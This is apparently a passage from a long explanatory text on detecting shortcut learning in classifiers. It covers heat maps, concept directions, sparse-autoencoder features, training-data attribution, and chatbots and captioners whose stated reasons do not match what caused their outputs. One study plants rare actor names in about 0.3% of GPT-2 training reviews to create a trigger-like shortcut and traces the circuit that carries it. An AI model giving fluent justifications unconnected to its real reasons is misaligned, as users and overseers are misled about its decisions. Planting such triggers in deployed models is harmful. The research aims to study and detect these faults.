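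On one of the two collections of shapes, the classifier correctly classified at least 98.7% of heat maps, whichever cue the models relied on. It did almost as well on heat maps for pictures that had no cue and belonged to a class unrelated to the cue, even though people could see no obvious sign of a fault in those maps. On the other collection, its accuracy was between 72% and 83%, and explanations by training example gave higher accuracy, between 80% and 89%.

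Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used as hard to interpret and not comparable between kinds of explanation. In a toy test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, close to the 1.000 of perfect maps. The criticism is fair and makes the exact scores in the earlier study less informative, but it does not affect the ratings by the 200 participants.

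The two findings are compatible, since a map can contain a statistical trace of a fault that people don't notice. But the trace is hard to use. To train their classifier, Cardozo and colleagues needed dozens of models that they knew relied on the cue, which an auditor with one model and no suspected cue would not have. Also, only the faulty models were trained on data containing the cue, so the classifier may have picked up other effects of that data as well as reliance on the cue.

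### Watermarks with and without meaning

The false alarms raise the question of what a heat map responds to. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the collection by adding a pale, translucent watermark:

- **Informative:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- **Uninformative:** half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
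- **Absent:** no picture had it.

They trained a standard convolutional network on each version, repeating this with five random splits of the data and five random starts. The networks trained on the informative version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern but only 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the uninformative version scored about 0.89 in both cases.

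The researchers then made heat maps of the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They measured

relative importance = (average score of watermark pixels) / (average score of all pixels)

A value of 1 means the watermark is no more important than the rest of the picture. The table gives the averages for dog pictures with the watermark. Deconvolution and Gradient SHAP are two other methods based on gradients.

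| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.97 and 1.24. All five methods therefore highlighted the watermark regardless of what the network had learned about it, most strongly for networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, gave the watermark a score of 1.58.

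Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%.

Clark and colleagues concluded that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning how much a feature stands out in the picture. To support this, they reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures did not change, and networks trained on the new code were about as accurate as before. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. This may be because its formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel's value and the baseline, so with a baseline of zero,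 a pixel coded as zero always gets zero importance.

A second experiment varied the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods, all except deconvolution, gave brightness more importance when the pictures were brighter, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

Some of the highlighting may still be faithful. A network can use the pixels of an uninformative watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath, so those pixels affect the output without being a shortcut. The watermark also affected networks trained without it, whose AUC fell from 0.90 on plain pictures to 0.87 when half of the pictures had the watermark. A map that highlights the watermark may therefore correctly show what affected one output and still mislead a user about the rule the network learned. This argument does not apply to the reversed colour code, where some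 methods gave opposite results for the same picture.

The study was limited to one network design and default settings, and it did not test LIME. The researchers also discarded the sign of each score, so they did not measure whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or "cat". A signed map might have separated the informative watermark from the uninformative one more clearly. Even without signs, all five methods gave the informative watermark slightly more importance than the uninformative one, but a user with a single model cannot make that comparison.

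### What this means for the horse tag

Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as the horse case and presented their results as a challenge to it. The finding that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag still holds, because the heat map was not the only evidence for it. The model's output also changed when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out or pasted it in.

Salience also fails to explain why the two models' maps differed. Both maps were made from the same photograph, so the tag was equally conspicuous, but only the Fisher vector model's map centred on it. The models' designs are very different, though, so LRP may have produced different maps for other reasons. Salience doesn't easily explain the aeroplane padding either, because plain blue borders have little structure to stand out.

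Clark and colleagues suggest that contrast could also explain the LRP maps that Lapuschkin and colleagues made of a network playing Atari games, where objects stand out from plain backgrounds. In Pinball, however, the trained network's maps ignored the flippers, although they are visible. Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games and found that the network scored by nudging the table and never used the flippers. Maps that showed only contrast would not have led them to this finding.

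The horse tag does not show that heat maps detect shortcuts reliably. If the tag had been equally common in every class, LRP might well have highlighted it anyway, and the researchers would have needed the same edits to show that the model did not rely on it. A less conspicuous shortcut, such as a background blur, might never have appeared on the map. SpRAy has the same weakness, because a conspicuous object can produce a cluster of similar maps whether or not the model relies on it. Its clusters are best treated as a list of possible shortcuts to test.

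### Comparing maps across models and datasets

If salience comes from the picture, it should affect the maps of different models in similar ways, so comparing models could cancel much of it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that compares three models. The first is the model under audit, such as a classifier of blond hair that may rely on gender. The second is a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which gender and hair colour are roughly unrelated. The third predicts gender.

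The software divides every heat map into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then calculates a partial correlation:

ρ = corr(e_audit, e_gender)

Here e_audit and e_gender are the parts of the two models' rankings that the reference model's ranking doesn't predict. A high value means that the audited model differs from the reference by relying on the areas that a gender classifier uses.

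The researchers trained hair classifiers on CelebA portraits, with only 25 pictures in each of the two small groups of exceptions and 4,975 in each of the other groups. The partial correlation was 0.85 or more for both network designs they tried, and it fell below zero as they added exceptions to make the groups more equal in size. They also used chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the cue was sex. There the partial correlation started at 0.76 or more and fell towards zero.

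Testing the networks' internal activations was less useful. A simple classifier could predict gender from them with an AUC of 0.982 for one of the most skewed hair models and 0.972 for its balanced counterpart. Both models therefore encoded gender, whether or not they relied on it much.

OSCAR does not require anyone to know where in the picture the cue is, which helps with X-rays, where people may be unable to see the cue. But someone has to suspect the attribute, label it and train two more models. The pictures must also line up, so that a region shows roughly the same thing in each. The reference model may have shortcuts of its own, and the method would then subtract them.

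Averaging over a dataset can hide a cue that appears in different places in different pictures. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore applied the same comparison to each picture separately. They calculated how much each region contributed to the audited model's agreement with the attribute model and to its agreement with the reference model. They then grouped pictures with similar patterns.

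Some groups had far more errors than others. The model misclassified nine of the ten portraits that best matched one CelebA pattern. Nine of the ten showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, and blond men were rare in the training data. The researchers also estimated each group's error rate on half of the test pictures and used it to rank the other half by predicted risk of error. Across five image collections and two network designs, the highest-ranked fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

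Masking tests only partly supported the maps. When the researchers covered the regions that the maps linked to the task, accuracy usually fell more than with random masks. Covering the regions linked to the shortcut often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, as it should if the maps were right. But the gap between the best and worst groups shrank in some collections and grew in others, so the regions marked as shortcuts did not reliably show what caused the errors.

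Neither method can name a cue that nobody has labelled. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried to name such cues for sound. They trained classifiers to recognise five sounds, once on clips where a second sound always accompanied the target, such as laughter with applause, and once on clips where it never did. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on new clips without the second sound. This happened in four of the five pairs, the exception being a dog classifier trained on clips that also contained a clock.

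The software silences short stretches of a clip, records how the classifier's output changes, and keeps the most important tenth of the recording. Six audio-language models, which take sound and answer in words, then describe that tenth. Finally, a language model looks for descriptions that recur within one class but not in the others, and keeps those that at least three of the six models agree on.

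| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Shortcut learned | What the software reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | laughter | yes | laughter, applause |
| Car | male speech | yes | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | female speech | yes | speaking, water splashing |
| Bird | wind | yes | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog | clock | no | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The software clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. Its description of the fourth, "continuous sound", was less clear, but it would at least give an auditor a reason to listen to the bird recordings for something other than birds.

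The researchers counted no false alarms, because the software never named an accompanying sound that the classifier did not rely on. But the clean datasets contained none of these sounds, so the software was unlikely to name one if the clips came from those datasets. The closest parallel to the uninformative watermark is the dog classifier, a single case in which the clock was audible but the classifier did not depend on it. The clean applause classifier also produced "beep" and "explosion", which the researchers traced to music that stopped abruptly and to the audio-language models mishearing applause. An auditor who did not know how the data had been made would have had to investigate both.

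## Finding a shortcut inside the network and in the training data

A heat map shows which parts of a picture affected a model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the hillside scores high, the model may be using its colour, its texture or the lack of trees. A heat map is also little help when the cue is something missing from the picture. To get past these limits, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its units output as they process an input, and trace outputs back to the training examples.

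### Concept directions

We can treat the activations of one layer as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) showed how to find a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept. To find the direction for "grass", a researcher runs pictures of grass and a set of random pictures through the network, records the layer's activations, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The concept direction v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the grass pictures.

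TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how the score for a class responds to a small step in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for picture x, and h is the calculation by which the later layers turn those activations into a class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

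"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" applied its method to two standard image networks. With only 30 pictures per concept, it found that the concept "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" reports a controlled test of TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to a chosen concept. Four networks were trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture, and how often the word matched the class varied between networks. Accuracy on pictures without words showed which cue each network relied on. All four relied mainly on the image to recognize cabs, but the cue they used for cucumbers depended on how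 reliable the words had been in training. TCAV scores agreed closely with these results, whereas people who saw heat maps picked the more important cue only 52% of the time.

TCAV measures how often a concept raises a class's score, not by how much. In the two-weight model, a step towards grass always raises the score for "sheep". Grass therefore has a TCAV score of 1 throughout training, both at step 100, when the model gets every indoor sheep wrong, and at step 1,000, when it gets them all right.

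A direction may also represent more than the concept it is named for. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed that a direction can mix several concepts or depend on where in the picture the concept appears. They also showed that directions from different layers can affect the output differently. Mixing is a particular risk with shortcuts. If most of the grass pictures also contain sheep, the "grass" direction will partly represent sheep. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting directions in several layers and checking how similar the directions for related concepts are.

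### Information that is present and information that is used

If a linear classifier can recognise grass from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about grass. Kim and colleagues found that such classifiers recognised colours well at every layer, and objects better in later layers. But the network may not use this information to produce its answer. For example, the hair classifiers in the OSCAR study encoded gender about as clearly whether they relied on it a lot or a little.

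Suppose a layer has two units, a picture produces the activations (2, 1), and the grass direction is (0.6, 0.8). Networks A and B are identical up to this layer, so a linear classifier finds grass equally well in both. They differ only in the weights that turn the activations into a score for "sheep".

Researchers test whether a network uses the information by removing it and checking whether the output changes, a method called ablation. Here they subtract the part of the activations that lies along the grass direction, which can also correct a model. That part has length 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6).

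| Network | Later weights | Sensitivity S | Score before | Score after removing grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.5) | 1.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| B | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Both networks contain the same information about grass, but only A uses it. Sensitivity and ablation agree here because the later calculation is linear. In a real network they can disagree, because S is a gradient and can vanish.

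Ablation has limits too. If the grass direction partly represents sheep, removing it will lower the score even in a network that ignores grass. Like editing the input, ablation misses a cue when another cue is enough to produce the answer.

### Concept scores and a growing shortcut

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept scores reflect a model's growing reliance on a planted shortcut. They added a block of solid colour, a different colour for each class, to a share of the training pictures. They raised this share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and trained a classifier at each level.

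The researchers then scored a fixed set of real concepts, such as blond hair, for every classifier. As a classifier relies more on the block, the real concepts should matter less and their scores should shrink. To measure reliance, the researchers subtracted each classifier's accuracy on pictures with the block from its accuracy on clean pictures. This difference falls as reliance grows, so if a method tracks the change, the average size of its scores should correlate strongly and positively with the difference.

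They compared several methods, including TCAV and one of their own. Their method uses a vision-language model to find pictures that show a concept, then hides the region containing the concept and measures how much the class probability changes.

| Method | CelebA portraits | COCO-Stuff scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Hiding the concept | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Neither TCAV correlation was statistically significant. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similar weakness when they tested only ordinary concepts. TCAV might still have detected the block itself, but Tokas and colleagues did not score it.

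Their method also agreed best with a reference measure of each concept's importance, but this is weaker evidence in its favour because the reference measure also came from hiding parts of pictures. The method cannot test a concept such as lighting, which has no region to hide.

### Features that nobody named in advance

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. Looking at single units doesn't solve this, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an additional small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

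x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the layer's activations, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

‖ε(x)‖ + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

so the sum has to stay close to x while the penalty, whose strength is λ, pushes most features to zero.

Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, without supplying concepts or labels. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as its layer has numbers. A person then works out what a feature means by reading the passages that activate it most and checking which words become more or less likely when it is removed. The autoencoders failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut in that remainder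 would not appear as a feature.

### A profession classifier that had learned gender

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT, which removes a shortcut from a classifier. They trained a classifier, based on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

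They then looked for the features that mattered most to the classifier's answers. The effect of a feature a is

effect = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

where m measures the classifier's error. Running the network again for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, in much the same way as integrated gradients. This gave 67 features. The researchers inspected each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

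The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are equal in size, the figures for profession and gender imply that the original classifier correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. Removing the features changed these figures to about 92% and 85%, so the classifier had been using the gender information in those features.

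For comparison, the researchers used the balanced data to select the 55 features with the largest effect on how well the answers matched gender. Removing those gave the same accuracy on profession but a worst-group accuracy of only 62.9%, so human judgement did at least as well as selection with labels. But the people judging the features had built the training set and knew gender was the shortcut, so the experiment does not show whether someone without that knowledge would have removed the same features.

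Later studies repeated the experiment with other autoencoders and models. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and raised worst-group accuracy after removal from 76.0% to 88.5%. It used balanced labels to help select features, so it did not test human judgement again.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied SHIFT to two larger models. They also tested two simpler methods: linear probing, which trains a classifier on a few autoencoder features, and a concept bottleneck, which classifies a text by how well it matches a list of named concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

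| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Linear probing | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 86.8% | 91.5% |

Removing features was much less effective here without retraining. The classifier had learned its weights with the gender features in place, and the remaining weights may have favoured one profession. Leftover reliance on gender was probably not the cause, since the measure of gender reliance was close to chance for both models (51.6% and 52.8%). On the larger model, both simpler methods did slightly better than SHIFT with retraining, but on Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues had measured 67.7% for a concept bottleneck and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

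### Where a language model processes an actor's name

Ablation can also show which parts of a network carry a shortcut from the input to the answer. To study this in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names.

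That was enough to create a strong shortcut. The model correctly classified 84.1% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54.3% when they contained the "negative" actor. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the "positive" actor. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified almost every review with a misleading name.

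GPT-2 has attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another, and layers called MLPs, which transform the information at each position. To find the parts responsible for the shortcut, the researchers ran the model on a review with the planted name, then on the same review with a neutral name. They copied the activations of one part at a time from the neutral run into the original run. If this changed the difference between the scores for "positive" and "negative", that part was carrying some of the name's influence.

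The largest direct effects came from a few attention heads in late layers, which took their information mainly from MLP layers, especially the first. At each position, GPT-2 uses only the words up to that point, so the information at the name's position pointed towards a label regardless of what the reviewer wrote afterwards. The late heads passed that information on to the answer.

The researchers tested this by copying only these parts' activations from reviews with the "negative" actor into positive reviews with a neutral name. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. The actor's name itself lowered it to 63.5%, so these parts accounted for slightly more than half of the name's effect.

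Misleading names reduced accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points before the heads were ablated and 6 points afterwards. Ablation changed accuracy with the original names by less than one point, so the heads had little other role in this task. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for ablated ones, so ablation may understate what a head normally contributes. It is also unclear whether other shortcuts or larger models work the same way.

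### Which training examples produced an output

Training-data attribution is the search for the training examples that led a model to give a particular answer. The direct test is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but doing this for every example would usually take far too much computation. Influence methods use gradients to estimate the effect. A training photograph counts as helpful if a training step that lowers the model's error on it would also lower the error on the test picture, and as harmful if the step would raise the error on the test picture.

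Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, measure this by the angle between two gradients:

influence = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train))

where each gradient shows how the loss L on that picture changes with the network's weights. A value of 1 means the two pictures push the weights in the same direction, and −1 means they push in opposite directions. Older methods called influence functions also take account of the curvature of the loss. Bacha and George got less useful results from them, because the top-ranked photographs were often outliers.

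In the two-weight model, the influence of a sheep on grass on an indoor sheep is

(−1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 1.04 = −0.92

All 950 photographs that follow the grass rule have this value, and all 50 exceptions have a value of 1. The ranking separates photographs that reinforce the shortcut from those that counter it, but someone still has to notice that the difference between them is grass.

Bacha and George therefore combine influence with a heat map. They calculate how the influence would change if each pixel of the training photograph changed slightly, and average the result over noisy copies. The map shows which part of the training photograph mattered for a particular test picture. In one example, a network had labelled a picture of a sheep "dog". One of the most harmful training photographs contained both a dog and a sheep, and the map highlighted the dog.

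They checked the maps on small photographs by training the network for one more step on an influential training picture with only some of its pixels kept. The average loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 when they kept the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest, and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%.

### A red patch that meant sheep

Bacha and George then planted a shortcut. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep. The test photographs had no square, and the network often labelled the sheep in them as cows.

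For one of these mistakes, they made an ordinary heat map with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions most important to a class. It mainly highlighted the sheep, which didn't help explain why the answer was wrong. The network had learned to rely on a red square, and the test picture didn't have one, so a heat map of that picture might at best have marked the empty corner.

The most influential training photographs showed sheep with the square, and the new maps highlighted the square more than the animal. Because the maps marked the cue in the training photographs, the test picture did not need to contain it, as it did in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. A researcher could confirm the explanation by adding the square to the misread photograph and checking whether the answer changes to "sheep".

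Bacha and George give no error rates for the sheep experiment, which is only an illustration, but they also measured the effect on photographs of dogs, ships and cars. They put a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the dog training pictures, then put the patch on test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network mislabelled more of these ships, and a larger share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch.

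Part of that rise may occur just because more training pictures have the patch, so more of the top-ranked ones would have it even if the ranking had nothing to do with the patch. Each level also had only five test pictures. All of them contained the patch, so the experiment did not measure how reliably the method finds a cue that is missing from the test picture.

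## Asking an image question-answering model why

Looking inside a network or tracing its training examples requires access that ordinary users do not have. A program that answers questions about pictures seems to offer an easier method, because anyone can ask it for a reason. Janelle Shane tried this in June 2018 with Visual Chatbot, an academic demonstration that answered typed questions about any photograph. She wrote on AI Weirdness that it did not tend to report sheep that weren't there, as earlier programs had, but it had similar trouble with goats in trees.

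Visual Chatbot's answers to further questions undermined its explanation. It also said that dogs have horns and that birds do not fly, so neither horns nor flight could distinguish animals in its account. It answered "no" to "do bunnies fly?" and "yes" to "can bunnies fly?". It nearly always answered "yes" to questions of the form "Do X have Y?", even when Shane asked whether bunnies had spaceships or lightsabers. When it could not name a colour, it said it couldn't tell because the photo was black and white, even if the photo was in colour.

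Shane had hoped people could question other algorithms the same way, for example by asking why they had turned down an application. Visual Chatbot's answers were a poor guide to its mistakes because of how it was designed.

### How the chatbot produced an answer

Das, Kottur and colleagues, in *Visual Dialog*, described the research behind the demonstration. Their models have an encoder, which combines three inputs into one list of numbers:

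- features of the picture, taken from a standard image network
- the dialogue so far, made up of a caption and all earlier questions and answers
- the new question

A decoder then turns these numbers into an answer. The researchers built one decoder that writes the answer word by word and another that ranks 100 candidate answers. Only the first is practical for a public chatbot, since nobody supplies candidates there. During training, it adjusts the weights to maximise

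Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, picture, dialogue, question)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of an answer that a person gave. The model therefore learns to make the human answer as probable as possible.

To collect those answers, Das and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One worker saw only a caption and asked questions to imagine the scene better, while the other saw the picture and answered. Each pair exchanged ten questions and answers. The paper's main experiments used a version of the dataset with about 1.2 million exchanges on 123,000 COCO photographs.

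Suppose the model has answered "it is a bird" and the user asks why. A person who had called something a bird would probably mention its wings or beak, so the model should give a high probability to words like these, even if it answered "bird" because of the branches. Training never compares a stated reason with the cause of an earlier output, and the workers could not have supplied that cause because they were describing pictures, not the model's workings.

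The model also receives its earlier answer only as text, without a record of the calculation that produced it. In one of the designs, the memory network, the encoder processes each past question and answer again and gives more weight to those that seem relevant to the new question. People wrote the captions in the dataset, but a user's own photograph has none, so another program presumably had to write one. If the mistake about the goats began in that caption, the part of the system that answered "why" did not make it.

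The answer about black-and-white photos probably came from the workers too. Because the person asking could not see the picture, some questions had no clear answer, and the dialogues contain replies such as "I can't tell". Workers also asked whether pictures were in colour. Someone looking at a black-and-white photo could reasonably have said that they couldn't tell what colour a coat was. The model seems to have learned to give this answer without learning to check whether the photo was black and white.

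### Answering from the wording of a question

The frequent "yes" answers look like a language prior, a tendency to answer from the wording of a question without using the image. Das and colleagues' results suggest that much of the models' accuracy came from the wording. A generative model that received only the question ranked the human answer first among 100 candidates 39.8% of the time. The best generative models, which also received the image and the dialogue, did so 42.3% of the time.

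This gap is small partly because the test was strict. The candidates could include both "yes" and "yes it is", and a model got no credit for choosing the wrong one. But people gained much more from the picture and dialogue. In a separate test with ten candidates, they ranked the original answer first 25.1% of the time from the question alone and 48.0% with both added.

A general preference for "yes" would not explain what Shane saw, because only 47% of the yes/no answers in the dataset were "yes". But a preference can depend on the opening words of a question, and an average over all questions would hide that.

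Such priors were very strong in an older dataset. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) had introduced visual question answering, in which a model answers a free-form question about an image, with a dataset of about 760,000 questions. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) measured how often someone could answer correctly without looking at the images. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%.

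The last figure is so high because the people who wrote the questions could see the pictures and rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one. Das and colleagues hid the picture from the questioner to reduce this bias, so the 87% does not apply to Visual Chatbot. Counting the answers to "Do X have Y?" in the published dialogues would show whether its habit came from its training data.

Goyal and colleagues then showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model trained on the original dataset gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of the pairs and got both right in 13.5%. Training on the new pairs changed these figures to 49.4% and 17.7%, so the prior weakened but did not disappear.

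Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, gave models a harder test of their reliance on priors. They kept the same kinds of photographs but divided the questions so that the common answers to each opening phrase differed between training and testing. For "what sport", the most common answer was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. The table compares accuracy on the usual division of the data and on this one. SAN and MCB are models that use the image, and MCB had won a 2016 competition on the task.

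| Model | All questions, usual | All questions, changed | Yes/no, usual | Yes/no, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening | 35.1% | 8.4% | 71.3% | 14.7% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 20.2% | 79.1% | 35.7% |
| SAN | 55.9% | 26.9% | 78.5% | 35.3% |
| MCB | 61.0% | 34.4% | 81.6% | 38.0% |

On yes/no questions, SAN did no better than the model that never received the picture. With the changed priors, all the models scored well below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Besides failing to find the answer in the picture, they had followed the training prior, which led them to the wrong answer.

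These results overstate how often the models would fail in ordinary use. Agrawal and colleagues split the data so that no combination of question opening and answer appeared in both training and testing. For some openings, the answer could therefore have been "no" throughout training and "yes" throughout testing. The experiment shows that the models relied heavily on the prior, but a milder change between training and testing would have reduced their accuracy less.

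### Questions as testimony and as probes

A user can learn about a model without believing its explanations, by changing the question or the picture and seeing how the output changes. Visual Chatbot's explanations were unreliable, but this method worked well for Shane. Changing "do" to "can" reversed an answer about the same animal, and Shane's questions about spaceships showed a preference for "yes" that sensible questions would have hidden.

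Pfungst had learned about Clever Hans in much the same way, by varying the conditions of each question. The paired photographs of Goyal and colleagues are also probes, but with these the question stays fixed and the picture changes.

The contradiction about horns makes the chatbot's account unreliable, but it does not prove that horns had no effect on how the model labelled the goats. The image features might have included something horn-like, while the answer about dogs might have come only from the wording of the question. To test whether horns mattered, someone would have to paint them out of the photograph and ask again what the animal was.

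Shane also asked too few questions to measure anything. She gave no counts, and chance may have affected some answers. The supplement to *Visual Dialog* explains that the researchers' demonstration video used a model that picked its words at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If the web version worked the same way, "can bunnies fly?" might have got a "no" on another try. A more careful test would ask each question many times, about several pictures and a blank one. If the share of "yes" answers stayed the same whatever the picture, the question's wording would be the likely cause.

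### Models trained to give reasons

Visual Chatbot was not designed to explain itself, but other researchers trained models to give reasons. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that names the species of a bird and adds a sentence such as "this is a black bird with a red eye". They called this kind of explanation a justification, because it describes how the visible evidence fits the output. An introspective explanation would instead describe how the model reached its output, for instance by naming a filter with a high activation. They chose justification because it seemed more useful to people who don't know how such models work.

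A classifier first predicts the species. A language model then receives that prediction along with features of the image, and writes the sentence. Its training minimises

L − λR

L is low when the model gives a high probability to sentences that people wrote about the same picture. R is the probability that a separate text classifier assigns to the correct species from the generated sentence alone, and λ sets the weight of R. The first term favours sentences that fit the picture, and the second favours details that distinguish the species. Neither term depends on which details the image classifier used. The people who wrote the original sentences were asked to describe the birds, not to explain anything.

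Hendricks and colleagues also told the language model that photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole showed a painted bunting, a very colourful bird. The sentences it wrote included colours that were not in the pictures, so the model had given reasons for a conclusion that the researchers had supplied. The picture still had some influence, because the sentence about the oriole mentioned red and yellow, which are close to the bird's real yellow-orange.

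Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system, with 1 as the best. The full version came first, with an average rank of 2.78. A version that was given only the species name, and therefore wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species, came second with 2.92. Experts can evidently rate an explanation almost as highly when the model that wrote it was not given the picture.

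Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected reasons written by people. *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an earlier paper on the same datasets, describes how annotators saw a picture, a question and its answer, and wrote what should follow the word "because". The later version of the dataset has about 42,000 such reasons for answers to questions, and a companion dataset has 54,000 for activities such as mowing a lawn.

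Like the annotators, the model answers first and explains afterwards. It uses its answer, the question and the picture to produce a sentence and a map of the relevant area. When asked whether the water in one photograph was calm, it answered "no" "because there are waves and foam". It gave equally fluent reasons for wrong answers. In one case it wrongly identified an activity as vacuuming, and both the sentence and the map pointed to an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner.

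That consistency can be useful. Park and colleagues asked people to guess whether the model had answered correctly, showing them the right answer but not the model's. Explanations raised the accuracy of these guesses from 57.5% to 70.0% for questions and from 51.5% to 80.5% for activities. But an explanation that mentions vacuuming reveals that the model answered "vacuuming", so people could spot the mistake without learning what caused it. The experiment therefore does not show that the explanations were faithful.

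### What people's reasons are based on

Training on human reasons would be safer if people reliably knew why they made their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gave evidence that they often do not. In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

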